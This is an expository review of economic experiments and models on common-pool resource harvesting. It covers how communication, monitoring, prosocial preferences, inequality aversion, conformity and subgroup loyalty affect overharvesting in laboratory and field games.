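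Verbal criticism has an advantage over fines because it doesn't use up anyone's earnings. The review of 123 experiments includes seven studies that let players penalize one another, usually at a cost to themselves, and only one of the seven found a substantial gain in efficiency. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) found that fines reduced overharvesting only when players could also talk.

According to Pedrazzini and colleagues, communication helps more in large groups than in small ones, and more when it is spoken than when it is written. Knowing that a conversation will follow doesn't increase cooperation. Communication also adds less when people already know one another, since they tend to cooperate well without it. Most of this evidence comes from games other than harvesting games.

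### Agreements that nobody can check

Harvesters may find it easier to make an agreement than to see whether others are keeping it. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, studied this problem with students who harvested tokens on a computer screen. Each group of five shared a grid of 841 squares, 210 of which held tokens at the start. In each four-minute period, players moved around collecting tokens worth 2 cents each.

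Every second, an empty square surrounded by eight tokens had a 1 percent chance of growing a new one. A square with only one token beside it had an eighth of that chance, and tokens never grew back on an empty screen. Players therefore did best to leave clusters of tokens in place and let them spread. An earlier study estimated that a group could collect about 665 tokens per period if it harvested as well as possible.

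Some groups saw the whole screen, including everyone's movements and running totals. In other groups, each player saw only the tokens and people within six squares. Every group played three periods without chat and three that each followed four minutes of typed chat. Some groups played the chat periods first. The main analysis covers 22 groups, 13 with a limited view and nine with a full view.

In the first period, groups with a full view depleted the resource faster and collected fewer tokens than groups with a limited view. Janssen suggests that conditional cooperators with a full view soon noticed others harvesting quickly and sped up too. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference in tokens has a p-value of 0.08. A limited view also hides most of the tokens, so players may have harvested more slowly just because they had to search.

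The advantage of a limited view did not last. In periods without chat, harvests fell by about 30 tokens per period in groups with a limited view and by 6 in groups with a full view. Janssen's estimates imply that groups with a limited view collected about 12 tokens more than groups with a full view in their first period without chat, but 35 fewer by their third. When groups could chat, their harvests rose by 52 tokens per period with a full view and by 20 with a limited one.

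Both kinds of group made similar agreements. Most agreed to leave isolated tokens alone, and many assigned one player to each corner and one to the middle. Some decided to wait at the start while the resource grew. Most also agreed to grab everything in the last 30 seconds, which made sense because leftover tokens were worth nothing.

But players with a limited view were worse at keeping these agreements. They were more likely to take tokens that had few other tokens nearby when no other player could see them, and the difference was clearest in the periods with chat, when they had usually agreed to leave such tokens alone. A few groups gathered in the middle of the screen at the start so everyone could check that the others were waiting.

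Real harvesters have found similar solutions. Janssen describes lobster fishers in Maine who assign each person permanent spots in a bay, so a trap in the wrong place reveals a violation. Farmers on some irrigation canals take water at fixed times. In some Alpine villages, people cut an agreed number of trees together on a set date, sort the timber into roughly equal stacks and assign the stacks to households by lot. Anyone who cuts a tree on another day is breaking the rules, so nobody has to count each household's harvest.

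### When talking takes time away from harvesting

Outside the laboratory, conversation usually takes time from other activities. Fishers, for example, may have to stop working to attend a meeting. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, added 22 groups that could chat only during the harvest, so players had to stop collecting tokens to type. Players with a limited view could also message only the people near them, so conversations often included only part of the group.

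Players who chatted during the harvest wrote far less, sending 8 to 11 messages per period compared with about 45 to 54 in groups that chatted before it. Chat during the harvest still helped. All 12 groups that gained it halfway through the session then collected 4 to 61 percent more, and their average rose from 340 tokens per period to 414. By comparison, the five groups that had a full view and gained pre-harvest chat went from 271 tokens to 480.

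Janssen and colleagues conclude that restricting talk did more harm than restricting vision. When they directly compared groups with limited and full views, the gains from talk did not differ significantly. This weakens the earlier evidence, drawn mainly from trends over three periods, that talk works better when players can see everyone.

The cost of talking may not explain why chat during the harvest helped less, because players who sent messages while tokens remained did not earn significantly less than those who stayed silent. These groups also had no time to plan before harvesting began, so they could lose much of the resource before reaching an agreement. Charging players for messages sent before the harvest would separate the effect of cost from that of timing.

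More messages did not mean better results. The group that improved most sent only 14 messages in three periods, while another that sent 55 improved by 9 percent. In the most successful group, three of the five players called for waiting or sharing within the first 40 seconds of chat. The best groups tended to combine promises with statements about what everyone should do, whereas many of the less successful ones mainly explained the game. A promise may also be more convincing when a player stops harvesting to send it, because the player gives up a chance to harvest.

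### After the talking stops

Groups usually do worse once they can no longer talk, but they may keep some of the benefit. When Janssen and colleagues pooled the 21 groups that had chat first, they found that these groups collected significantly fewer tokens after chat ended. In Janssen's earlier analysis, having chatted before still added about 98 tokens per period.

The benefit of talking may last longer if people can see whether others are keeping to the agreement. In the combined data, with a full view, groups that had already chatted collected an estimated 129 more tokens per period than groups that had not yet talked. With a limited view, the difference was only 25 tokens and was not significant. However, the larger estimate comes from four groups.

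Janssen also reports that players with a full view kept avoiding isolated tokens after chat ended, while those with a limited view gradually stopped. The averages follow this pattern, but the statistical tests do not establish it. Janssen treats a p-value of 0.19 as evidence that two harvesting patterns differ, although it is too high to rule out chance.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) and Cardenas and colleagues (2004) found that the benefit of a single conversation faded fairly quickly. Groups that could talk repeatedly kept cooperation high because they could revisit their plans and discuss what to do when someone broke them.

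## How much does concern for others reduce harvests?

When groups talk, they often keep agreements that selfish players would break. Many harvesters must therefore care about something besides their own earnings. In theory, if everyone cares even mildly about others, the group recovers much of the rent lost to overharvesting. In experiments, people who divide money generously tend to harvest less, but restraint also depends on how much they expect others to take, and a few selfish players can undo it.

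### A weight on other people's earnings

Suppose every player in the investment game gives each of the others a prosocial weight of g. As before, an extra token earns 18 − 0.25X more than it would outside and lowers the return on every other token by a quarter of a unit. A player with x tokens in the resource now counts the damage to the other players' X − x tokens at a rate of g, as well as the damage to their own, and so stops adding tokens when

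18 − 0.25X − 0.25x − 0.25g(X − x) = 0.

If all n players harvest equally, x is X/n, and the equilibrium total is

X = 72n/(n + 1 + g(n − 1)).

The 72 in this formula is the total at which rent disappears. The formula gives the selfish equilibrium when g = 0 and the social optimum of 36 when g = 1. *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026) derives the same result for any resource whose average return falls linearly. The table applies the formula to eight players.

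| Prosocial weight | Tokens per player | Total | Share of maximum rent | Share of the lost rent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 64 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 59.4 | 58% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 55.4 | 71% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 46.1 | 92% | 87% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 36 | 100% | 100% |

A weight of 0.2 on others' payoffs recovers about half of the rent that selfish players lose. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 recovers only another 13 percent of that loss, because the loss grows with the square of the excess harvest. Halving the excess from 28 tokens to 14, for example, cuts the loss from 196 units of rent to 49.

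Spite, a negative weight on others' payoffs, reduces rent more than an equal positive weight raises it. At a weight of −0.1, eight players keep only 14 percent of the maximum rent. At −1/7, they reach Gordon's open-access point, where no rent is left.

Concern for others matters most in large groups. If players put a weight of 0.2 on each other player's payoff, a pair keeps 94 percent of the maximum rent and a group of a hundred keeps 57 percent, compared with 89 and 4 percent for selfish players. However, in the larger group this weight requires a lot of generosity. Someone with those preferences would give up $19 so that each of the 99 others could have $1.

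People may instead have a limited amount of concern to divide among the others in their group. In a group of eight, a weight of 0.2 on each of the other seven gives a total weight of 1.4. If players in a group of a hundred spread the same 1.4 over 99 people, they keep only 9 percent of the maximum rent. How well concern for others can protect a large fishery therefore depends on whether total concern grows with the number of people affected.

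### When only some players care

Selfish players respond to altruists' restraint by harvesting more. Suppose one player in a group of eight places a weight of 0.2 on the others' earnings and the other seven are selfish. In equilibrium, the altruist puts nothing into the resource and the others put in 9 tokens each, for a total of 63, compared with 64 if all eight were selfish. If the altruist added one token, it would earn about 2 units of rent but reduce the others' combined rent by almost 16. Weighted at 0.2, that loss is about 3 units, which is more than the gain. The altruist therefore earns no rent, while each selfish player earns 20.25 instead of 16.

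If four of the eight players place a weight of 0.2 on the others' payoffs and everyone has 25 tokens, these altruists each put 1.6 tokens into the shared resource and the selfish players each put in 13.1. The group recovers a third of the rent lost to overharvesting, but each selfish player earns eight times as much rent as each altruist.

Altruists of this kind also take less when others take more, because an extra token does more damage when others have more tokens in the resource. Conditional cooperators take more when others do. Falk and colleagues left altruism out of their analysis for this reason, and because altruists would not pay to fine anyone.

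### Disliking unequal earnings

Falk and colleagues used a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people care about how their earnings compare with those of others. A player loses α units of satisfaction for each unit by which they are behind another player and β for each unit by which they are ahead, averaged over all the other players. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is less than 1 and no greater than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. In a two-person game, someone with a β of 0.5 would be equally happy to keep a dollar or give it to a poorer partner. Someone with an α of 4 would pay $1 to reduce a richer partner's earnings by $1.25.

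When everyone in the investment game harvests the same amount, nobody is ahead or behind. A player who takes more gets ahead, which costs β, and one who takes less falls behind, which costs α. Both costs discourage players from moving away from what the others do, so many different equal harvests can be equilibria. With eight players who all have the same α and β, an equal harvest of x tokens is an equilibrium if

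72(1 − β)/(1 + 8(1 − β)) ≤ x ≤ 72(1 + α)/(1 + 8(1 + α)).

Falk and colleagues illustrate their model with a player whose α is 4 and β is 0.6. Eight such players could settle on any equal harvest from 6.9 to 8.8 tokens each. They would keep 73 percent of the maximum rent at 6.9 tokens and 10 percent at 8.8. The range always includes the selfish harvest of 8 tokens, so players who dislike inequality may still harvest that amount if they expect the others to.

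To reach the social optimum this way, all eight players would need an extreme dislike of being ahead, with a β of at least 0.875. In a two-person game, a player with that β would give a dollar to a poorer partner even if only 15 cents arrived. The required β is (n − 1)/n, so it rises from 0.5 in a pair to 0.99 in a group of a hundred.

### How a selfish player undoes restraint

Suppose eight players with 25 tokens each put in 7 and each earn a rent of 28. A selfish player among them does better by putting in 11.5, which earns 33 and leaves the others with 20 each. Each of the other seven can then earn more by adding tokens, which also narrows the gap with the selfish player. If their α is 4 and β is 0.6, these benefits outweigh their dislike of getting ahead of the other six. Harvests then rise until everyone puts in 8.

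Falk and colleagues point out that if a quarter of people are purely selfish, only about 10 percent of randomly chosen groups of eight have no selfish member. They therefore expect restraint to be uncommon when players cannot talk to or fine one another.

Some restraint can survive if the members harvest different amounts. In a group of eight, this requires at least five unselfish players. With exactly five, each must dislike being ahead (β) at least three quarters as much as being behind (α). With seven, one sixth as much is enough. But the reduction in the total harvest may be small. If seven players have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6, the best they can do is harvest about 7.6 tokens each while the selfish player takes 9.3, which lowers the total from 64 to about 63.

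A group of mostly fair-minded people can therefore end up close to the selfish equilibrium. Fines can reverse this outcome, because players who have earned less can use them to reduce a heavy harvester's earnings without harvesting more themselves. Falk and colleagues describe a public goods game by Fehr and Gächter. In the last round, 82.5 percent of players contributed everything when they could fine one another, but most of the same people contributed almost nothing when they could not.

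Dislike of inequality doesn't explain all of this punishment. In another public goods game, a fine cost the punisher as much as it took from the target, so it could not narrow the gap between them. Nearly 47 percent of the players who cooperated still fined free-riders. They seem to have acted out of reciprocity, the wish to reward people who behave kindly and hurt people who do not.

Multiple equilibria also help explain why talking raises earnings. A group can agree on one of the better outcomes, and members who dislike earning more than others have a reason to keep the agreement. In the investment game with 25 tokens each, groups that never talked earned 21 percent of the maximum rent, groups that talked once earned 55 percent, and groups that talked repeatedly earned 73 percent. Agreeing on a target would not be enough if some members were selfish, so Falk and colleagues suggest that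 people also limit their harvests to avoid the others' disapproval.

It is less clear why groups that can't talk so rarely find the better equilibria. In *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?*, Wolff (2017) measured participants' preferences and worked out the resulting equilibria. Having more than one equilibrium was fairly common even in a standard three-player game, and equilibria with positive contributions occurred far more often than Fehr and Schmidt's estimates of α and β would suggest. Wolff notes that this makes it harder to explain why contributions in repeated games don't settle at these positive levels.

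### What harvests reveal about concern

The formula for the prosocial weight can also be used in reverse to find the weight that would produce an observed harvest. In the last round of the six investment game sessions described earlier, groups invested between 60 and 78 tokens, which corresponds to weights between 0.09 and −0.23, most of them close to zero. But the calculation assumes that all players have the same weight and make no mistakes, so it can't distinguish spite from error or altruism from caution.

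People who depend on a common-pool resource harvested with much more restraint in one experiment. Velez, Stranlund and Murphy (2009), in *What motivates common pool resource users?*, recruited 420 people from fishing communities on Colombia's Pacific and Caribbean coasts and the Magdalena River. Fishing was the main activity for most of them. They played ten rounds of a common-pool game in groups of five, without talking, and earned about a day's wage.

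Each player could take up to eight units per round. Selfish players would take six in equilibrium, while the group would earn the most if everyone took one. Players actually took 4.6 on average, and this was almost the same in all three regions. If everyone took 4.6 units, the group would recover about half of the earnings that selfish players lose. A prosocial weight of about 0.19 would produce the same average in equilibrium.

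That figure probably exaggerates how much the players cared about one another. The selfish choice was near the top of the range, so mistakes would tend to lower harvests. Someone who chose at random between zero and eight would take four units on average and look even more generous than the actual players. In the investment game with 25 tokens, by contrast, random choices would average 12.5, well above the selfish harvest of 8. In two of the three Colombian regions, players took about 0.17 more units for each additional year of schooling. This could mean that some of the restraint was confusion, or that educated players were quicker to take advantage of other people's restraint.

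### Matching what others are expected to take

To find out why players held back, Velez and colleagues asked them in every round how much they expected the other four to take. Players with different motives should respond differently to that expectation.

| Motive | What a player does on expecting others to take more |
|---|---|
| Own earnings only | Takes less, unless the limit prevents it |
| Fixed weight on others' earnings | Takes less, and cuts back faster than a selfish player |
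| Dislike of inequality, or reciprocity | Usually takes less at first, then matches the others |
| Conformity | Takes more, if the wish to conform is strong enough |

Conformity here means that a player feels worse the further their harvest is from the average they expect the others to harvest. A player can conform without caring what the others earn.

Players took more when they expected others to take more, over the whole range of expectations. For each extra unit they expected every other player to take, they took about 0.4 to 0.5 units more. The pattern held in all three regions, although the communities differed in ethnic make-up, type of fishery and how closely they followed fishing rules. Velez and colleagues concluded that a mixture of self-interest and strong conformity best described the average player, and that altruism, reciprocity and dislike of inequality did not fit the behaviour.

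The result is good evidence against a fixed concern for others as the main reason for restraint. An equal weight of 0.19 would match the average harvest, but players with that weight would have taken less when they expected others to take more. The evidence for conformity is weaker. Players earned nothing for accurate predictions, and some may have assumed that others would behave as they did, in which case their own harvests shaped their expectations rather than the reverse. The averages may also combine several types of player, none of whom behaves like the average.

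Velez and colleagues mention two other explanations. Players who struggled to work out the best choice may have copied what they thought others would do, and people who knew one another may have followed their communities' existing norms. Whatever the reason, restraint that follows expectations could be fragile. Players underestimated the others' harvests by about 0.7 units per person, and the estimates suggest they would have taken about 0.3 units more themselves if they had predicted correctly. Yet harvests rose little over the ten rounds, with a clear increase only along the Magdalena River.

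### When players have unequal endowments

Theories based on the three main motives also failed to predict what happened when some players had more tokens than others. In *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games*, 64 students played the eight-player investment game in fixed groups. In random order, they played 20 rounds in which every member had 10 tokens, 20 in which every member had 25, and 20 in which four members had 10 and four had 25. After every round, they saw how much each member had put into the resource.

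Purely selfish players would put in 8 tokens in all three conditions. If players dislike inequality, those with 25 tokens should put in less than those with 10, because they are already ahead. They should also put in less if they are the only altruists. With an altruism weight of 0.1, they would put in 5.3 tokens each, and those with 10 would put in all 10.

The students did the opposite. When endowments were unequal, those with 25 tokens put in more than 8 on average, and those with 10 put in fewer. This lowered the poorer players' earnings by 13 percent and the richer players' only slightly. The paper suggests that the richer players may have felt entitled to more, or wanted to increase their lead. The richer players also put in more than they did when everyone had 25 tokens, so a large endowment alone does not explain their behaviour.

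Overharvesting without spite might explain the results. Suppose players with 25 tokens always put in one more than their best reply, perhaps because they have tokens to spare, while players with 10 put in exactly their best reply. When endowments are unequal, the richer players then put in 9.1 tokens and the poorer ones 7.1. When everyone has 25, they all put in 8.2, because each reacts to the others' overharvesting. These figures rank in the same order as the results. With only eight groups, the experiment is also too small to show much about how common each motive is.

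Some people do seem to be spiteful, however. Velez and colleagues cite a common-pool experiment by Casari and Plott in which about a third of the participants were either altruistic or spiteful, and most of those were spiteful. The average weight can therefore be near zero even when some people care about others and some want to hurt them.

### Do measured preferences predict harvests?

A more direct approach is to measure people's concern for others separately, then see how much they harvest. Psychologists usually measure this concern by asking people to choose among ways to divide points between themselves and another person. They classify those who favour high joint earnings as prosocial and those who favour their own earnings, or their lead over the other person, as proself. Kopelman and colleagues cite three studies, published between 1986 and 1997, in which proself people harvested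 significantly more from a shared resource than prosocial people did.

These choices don't show exactly what prosocial people care about. Suppose someone chooses 500 points each over 560 for themselves and 300 for the other person. They give up 60 points and the other person gets 200 more, so a prosocial weight of at least 0.3 would explain the choice. But someone who only dislikes being ahead would make the same choice if their β were at least 0.23. Those two people could respond very differently to a selfish player in a harvesting game.

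Preferences measured in an experiment also predict how people use a real fishery. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied fishers who got most or all of their income from open-access fishing grounds. They measured cooperativeness with a public goods game and patience with choices between earlier and later rewards, then compared the results with the fishers' gear. Gear matters because nets with small meshes catch fish before they can breed.

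Fishers who cooperated more in the public goods game exploited the fishing grounds less, as did more patient fishers. Patience did not predict contributions to the public good, as expected in a game with no delayed effects. This makes it less likely that both measures just picked out people who wanted to impress the researchers.

Patience can reduce harvests even among selfish people. In the fish war model, eight selfish players leave a third of the stock to regrow if their discount factor is 0.96, but only 16 percent if it is 0.72. A patient fisher who uses a wide-meshed net may therefore be protecting their own future catch.

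Cooperativeness is harder to interpret because contributions to a public good depend on what people expect others to do as well as on concern for others. Kölle (2018) separated some of these influences in a public goods game with delayed costs or benefits. The delays changed contributions by altering how much cooperation people expected from others and how willing they were to match it, and they affected impatient people more. Delaying costs and benefits equally did not change contributions.

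The link between cooperativeness and gear is also a correlation. Fishers who use less harmful gear may have had better experiences of cooperation, or may be able to afford better nets. Selection could matter too, since a survey of working fishers misses those who have already quit fishing. In *Die Hard*, Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2025) address the related question of what characterizes resource users who persist in the tragedy of the commons.

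### Following a rule

Some people may harvest less because they think a rule requires it, even if they care little about the other harvesters. A driver who waits at a red light on an empty road loses time without helping anyone. In *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured this tendency by testing whether participants would follow a rule that cost them money. The participants then played a common-pool game in which the stock regrew.

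Groups needed enough rule-followers to preserve even a fast-growing stock, although selfish players in the paper's model would preserve such a stock on their own. One likely reason is that a player benefits from waiting to harvest only if the others wait too. Reliable rule-followers could make members more confident that others will wait, so even selfish members would have less reason to rush.

People who follow costly rules may also be more patient or care more about others, so the finding does not establish that rule-following itself saved the resource. To separate these motives, an experimenter could replace the other harvesters with computer players whose earnings go to nobody, so that concern for others gives a participant no reason to hold back. Announcing the computer players' harvests in advance would fix what the participant expects them to take. Comparing sessions with and without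 a stated harvest limit would then show how much people restrain themselves just because there is a rule.

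## What if people care only about their own subgroup?

Fishers may catch less for the sake of their own village without caring about the next village along the coast. This is localized prosociality, or caring more about members of one's own subgroup than about outsiders. In theory, it protects a shared resource less than equal concern for everyone would, especially when there are many subgroups. Experiments on divided groups have had mixed results. When subgroup members share their catch, caring about one another can even make them harvest more.

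### A model of two groups

In *Localized Prosocial Preferences, Public Goods and Common-Pool Resources*, Tilman, Dixit and Levin (2018) studied concern limited to one's own subgroup, using a theoretical public goods game. People in two groups each divide a fixed budget of money or time between private effort, which helps only themselves, and public effort, which can raise incomes in both groups. A farmer, for example, might divide the week between tending a field and repairing a canal that also serves the next village.

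Suppose the groups are identical, with n members each. Everyone has a budget B and spends x of it privately and z publicly, so x + z = B. Each unit of public effort creates λ units of the public good for the contributor's own group and μ units for the other group, so μ measures how much the benefits spill over. If everyone contributes z, each group receives Z = (λ + μ)nz units, and each person's income is

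y = [αx^ρ + β(Z/n^θ)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α is the productivity of private effort, β is the productivity of the public good, and θ measures congestion. If θ is 0, extra users don't dilute the public good. If θ is 1, each person's benefit depends on the average contribution instead of the total.

The remaining parameter, ρ, determines how easily private effort can replace the public good. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). People need the two in nearly fixed proportions when σ is close to zero, and the two become almost interchangeable as σ gets very high.

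People give a prosocial weight of g to others in their own group and a smaller weight, h, to people in the other group. Each person chooses the split between private and public effort that maximizes the weighted sum of incomes, given what the others do.

To measure how much such concern achieves, Tilman and colleagues compare the combined income of both groups in three cases. Call it W₀ when everyone is selfish, W₁ when everyone gives all others a weight of 1, and W at the actual weights. The share of the welfare gap closed is

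(W − W₀)/(W₁ − W₀).

It is 0 if concern achieves nothing and 1 if it brings both groups to the social optimum.

### Why private alternatives matter

Public effort benefits people in both groups, but a selfish contributor counts only their own benefit. With prosocial weights, the share of the total benefit that a contributor counts is

s = [λ(1 + g(n − 1)) + μhn]/[n(λ + μ)].

The model's equations imply that if people count only a share s of the public good's benefit, the ratio of the public good to private effort is s^σ times the best ratio for society. If they count half of the benefit, the ratio is 71 percent of the best one when σ is 0.5 but only 3 percent when σ is 5.

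The table shows an example with two groups of ten. A contribution benefits both groups equally, and the average contribution determines each person's benefit. Everyone would do best if each person split their budget evenly.

| Weight on insiders | Weight on outsiders | Share of benefit counted | Gap closed, poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | Gap closed, good substitutes (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.5% | 31% | less than 0.1% |
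| 0.5 | 0 | 27.5% | 76% | 3% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 93% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 94% | 28% |

When the public good is hard to replace, private effort achieves little without it, so even selfish people in this example put 18 percent of their budget into public effort. Further contributions raise incomes steeply at first, so a little concern for others closes much of the gap. When private effort is a good replacement, selfish people contribute almost nothing. People contribute a lot only if they count nearly all of the benefits, including those that go to others. If half of the benefits go to the other group, people who care only about their own group never contribute much.

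Spillovers therefore matter most when good private alternatives exist. In one of the paper's examples, when σ is 5, strong concern for insiders brings welfare close to the optimum only if very little of the benefit reaches the other group. When σ is 1.1, the size of the spillover makes little difference.

Tilman and colleagues suggest that flood protection has good private alternatives, because households can raise their own homes instead of paying toward a levee. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions has few, so they expect modest concern for others to achieve more there. These are possible applications and do not test the model. The model also predicts that unequal budgets can cause free-riding between groups. If one group is much richer and contributes a lot, members of the poorer group may do best by contributing nothing.

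The model only partly resembles harvesting. Congestion makes a public good more like a common-pool resource, but everyone in a group still gets an equal share, unlike in a fishery. The percentages above therefore don't apply to the investment game.

### Subgroups in the investment game

The formula for the prosocial weight in the investment game needs only one change. If players care only about a subgroup of k people, including themselves, they count the damage to k − 1 others instead of n − 1, and the equilibrium total becomes

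X = 72n/(n + 1 + g(k − 1)).

With eight players, selfish harvesting yields a rent of 128, and the maximum is 324. The table shows how much of that gap each weight closes.

| Weight | Covers all eight players | Covers subgroups of four | Covers pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 27% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 55% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 40% |

People who give the payoffs of others in their subgroup a weight of 1, the same as their own, still overharvest. Each subgroup behaves like a single selfish player, so two subgroups of four put in 48 tokens, the same total as two selfish individuals. The loss grows with the number of subgroups. A hundred people divided into two subgroups of 50 would keep 89 percent of the maximum rent, but in 25 subgroups of four they would keep only 15 percent. If they instead gave everyone else's payoff a weight of just 0.2, they would keep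 57 percent.

A little concern for outsiders can help considerably. If eight players in two subgroups of four give insiders a weight of 0.5 and outsiders a weight of 0.1, they close 64 percent of the gap, compared with 55 percent when they give outsiders no weight. Hostility toward outsiders can undo the benefit of caring about insiders. A weight of −0.375 on the four outsiders exactly cancels a weight of 0.5 on the three insiders, and the group harvests as much as eight selfish players.

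Concern for insiders can also hurt the subgroup that has it. Suppose four players give each other a weight of 0.5, the other four are selfish, and everyone has 25 tokens. The caring players put in 4.4 tokens each, and the selfish players respond by putting in 10.9 each. The caring players then earn a rent of about 12 each, compared with 16 if all eight were selfish, while the selfish players earn about 30 each. Restraint within one village may therefore mainly benefit rival villages, unless they hold back too.

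### Neighbours and the wider region

In *Leveling up*, Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues (2019) tested whether attachment to a neighbourhood keeps people from supporting a wider group. They ran an online public goods game with 616 residents of four districts in the German cities of Heidelberg and Mannheim. Each person divided €8 between a private account, a local fund for their group of four, and a regional fund for their group and another group of four. Only some participants learned that the other three people in their group were their neighbours.

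Every euro put into the local fund paid 50 cents to each of its four members. Every euro put into the regional fund paid either 25 or 50 cents to each of its eight members. Raising the regional return from 25 to 50 cents increased regional contributions by €1.76 among people who did not know that the members of their small group were neighbours, and by €1.60 among those who did.

The second increase is about 10 percent smaller, but the difference is not statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only a reduction of 30 percent or more, so it could have missed a moderate local bias. Participants with above-average attachment to their district gave more to the local fund when they knew it benefited neighbours. Their response to the higher regional return also looked smaller, at €1.34 compared with €1.74, but this difference was not significant either.

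The test was also mild because, when both funds returned 50 cents per member, neighbours gained as much from a regional contribution as from a local one. People who cared only about their neighbours therefore had no reason to prefer the local fund, while anyone who cared even slightly about outsiders had a reason to choose the regional one.

In a further treatment with 232 people, the regional fund paid 25 cents to each member of the contributor's local group and 75 cents to each outsider. Moving a euro to the regional fund now cost the contributor and each neighbour 25 cents. Someone who values a neighbour's money half as much as their own would find this worthwhile only if they valued an outsider's money at least 21% as much as their own. Compared with a regional fund that paid everyone 25 cents, contributions were €0.55 higher among people who did not know about their neighbours and €0.11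 lower among those who did. This suggests a local bias, but the evidence is too imprecise to establish one. Gallier and colleagues also note that the unequal returns might have discouraged people for other reasons, such as a dislike of inequality.

### Rewards within a subgroup

A subgroup can also influence cooperation by deciding whom to reward and punish. A public goods experiment published in 2020, with 584 students in Japan, compared groups of 16 in which each member could reward or punish all 15 others with groups of 16 in which each member could reward or punish only three. Students played 15 rounds. After contributing, they could spend tokens to raise or lower another player's earnings by three times the amount spent.

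In two conditions, each contributed token paid 0.1 tokens to every member of the group of 16, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the whole group but only 0.4 to a subgroup of four. Contributions stayed high when students could reward and punish everyone, but were significantly lower and declined over time when students could reward and punish only members of their own subgroup. In a third condition, with the same subgroups, each contributed token paid everyone 0.4 tokens, so it returned 1.6 to the contributor's subgroup, and contributions remained high.

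Students in the condition where contributing cost the subgroup more than it returned also targeted their rewards less at generous contributors. This fits the idea that people enforce cooperation when it benefits those around them. But each condition had only 10 to 12 groups of 16. Being able to reward 15 people instead of three could also have helped, by giving students more choice of whom to single out.

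In the investment game, whether restraint helps or hurts a subgroup depends on how much everyone is already harvesting. With two equal subgroups and a total of 64 tokens, a subgroup gains 5.75 units of rent when one member withdraws a token. At 48 tokens, it loses 0.25 units. Subgroups that enforce restraint only for their own benefit might therefore bring the total down from 64 to 48, but would have no reason to continue toward the optimum of 36.

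### Helping insiders by hurting outsiders

Cooperation within a subgroup can also directly harm outsiders, as when a village builds a dam that reduces the water available downstream. Delaney and Jacobson studied this in *Those Outsiders* (2013), using a public goods game with 236 decision makers at Georgia State University. Members of a group of four could keep tokens worth 2 cents each or contribute them to a fund that paid every member 1 cent per token. In some rounds, each contributed token also took 3 cents from each of two outsiders.

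Contributing therefore cost the contributor 1 cent, gave the other insiders 3 cents and cost the outsiders 6 cents. Someone with a weight of 0.5 on insiders would contribute if their weight on outsiders was below 0.08. In this game, concern for insiders can make people do more harm than selfish players, who would contribute nothing.

Participants contributed 47 percent of their tokens when there were no outsiders. They contributed 25 percent when the outsiders came from other decision-making groups in the same session and 43 percent when the outsiders sat in a separate room and made no decisions. Only the drop to 25 percent was statistically significant.

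This may mean that people care more about outsiders who are nearby, but the two kinds of outsider differed in other ways. Outsiders in the same session were making similar choices, and any participant might turn out to be an outsider for another group. The difference between nearby and remote outsiders was no longer significant once Delaney and Jacobson excluded each participant's second set of rounds.

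Participants showed less restraint when they could exchange favours. In another version, members took turns receiving 3 cents per contributed token instead of 1. The others contributed about 36 percent of their tokens whether or not this harmed nearby outsiders, who could not return favours. They gave more when the member whose turn it was had previously been generous to them. With nearby outsiders, for example, they contributed 41 percent to help a generous member and 29 percent to help an ungenerous one.

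### Dividing a fishery in two

Some governments divide a fishery into areas and let a local group manage each one, an approach called territorial use rights. In *TURF Wars*, Brozyna and Walsh (2019) tested one risk of this approach in a common-pool game with 108 students in the United States. In the undivided version, six players shared one pool. In the divided version, two groups of three each had a pool half as large, but members could also poach from the other group's pool.

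The split did not change the basic incentives. In both versions, everyone would do best if each player took 10 tokens in total, while selfish players would each take 17.1, or about 8.6 from each pool in the divided fishery.

| Average per player per round | Undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from own pool | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| Poached from the other pool | – | 5.5 |
| Total harvest | 14.0 | 16.8 |
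| Earnings | 54.7 | 34.4 |

Dividing the fishery raised harvests by a fifth and cut earnings by 37 percent. Much of the increase in harvests could be explained by players caring only about their own group. In the undivided fishery, players who put a weight of about 0.32 on all five others would harvest 14.0 tokens. If they put the same weight on only the two others in their own group, they would harvest 15.7 tokens in the divided fishery, which would account for about three fifths of the increase. However, this calculation leaves out the fines in the experiment and assumes that all players are alike.

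Brozyna and Walsh suggest that players cooperated with their own group and compensated by poaching from the other. The harvests give only weak support for this explanation. Selfish players would also take less from their own pool once a second one became available. The students took more from their own pool and less from the other than selfish players would. The rules may have contributed to this pattern, because players could legally take a limited amount from their own pool but risked a fine of a quarter of their earnings if they poached.

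In half of the rounds, players could chat with their own group and then vote on its harvest limit and how closely to monitor it. This self-management reduced the average harvest in the undivided fishery from 15.2 tokens to 12.8. In the divided fishery, where players couldn't talk to the other group, the reported averages imply a smaller fall, from about 17.5 to 16.1. The difference in how much self-management helped in the two fisheries was not statistically significant. It did not reduce poaching, which averaged 5.7 tokens with self-management and 5.3 without it. Brozyna and Walsh cite a common-pool experiment by Schmitt and colleagues (2000) in which limiting communication to part of the group also reduced cooperation.

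### Rival fishing communities

*The Perils of Peer Punishment* (de Melo and Piaggio, 2015) reports a common-pool experiment with small-scale fishers in Uruguay, in which some groups came from a single community and others mixed fishers from different communities. According to the 2012 version, the mixed groups did not overexploit the resource more than the single-community groups, even though the communities were sometimes in conflict over fishing territory.

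Localized prosociality predicts higher harvests in the mixed groups, because each fisher has fewer people from their own community to consider. Fishers may have cared little about the others in either type of group, or almost as much about people from other communities as about their own. People from the same village may also be close rivals, as Hoenow suggested about the villagers in Namibia.

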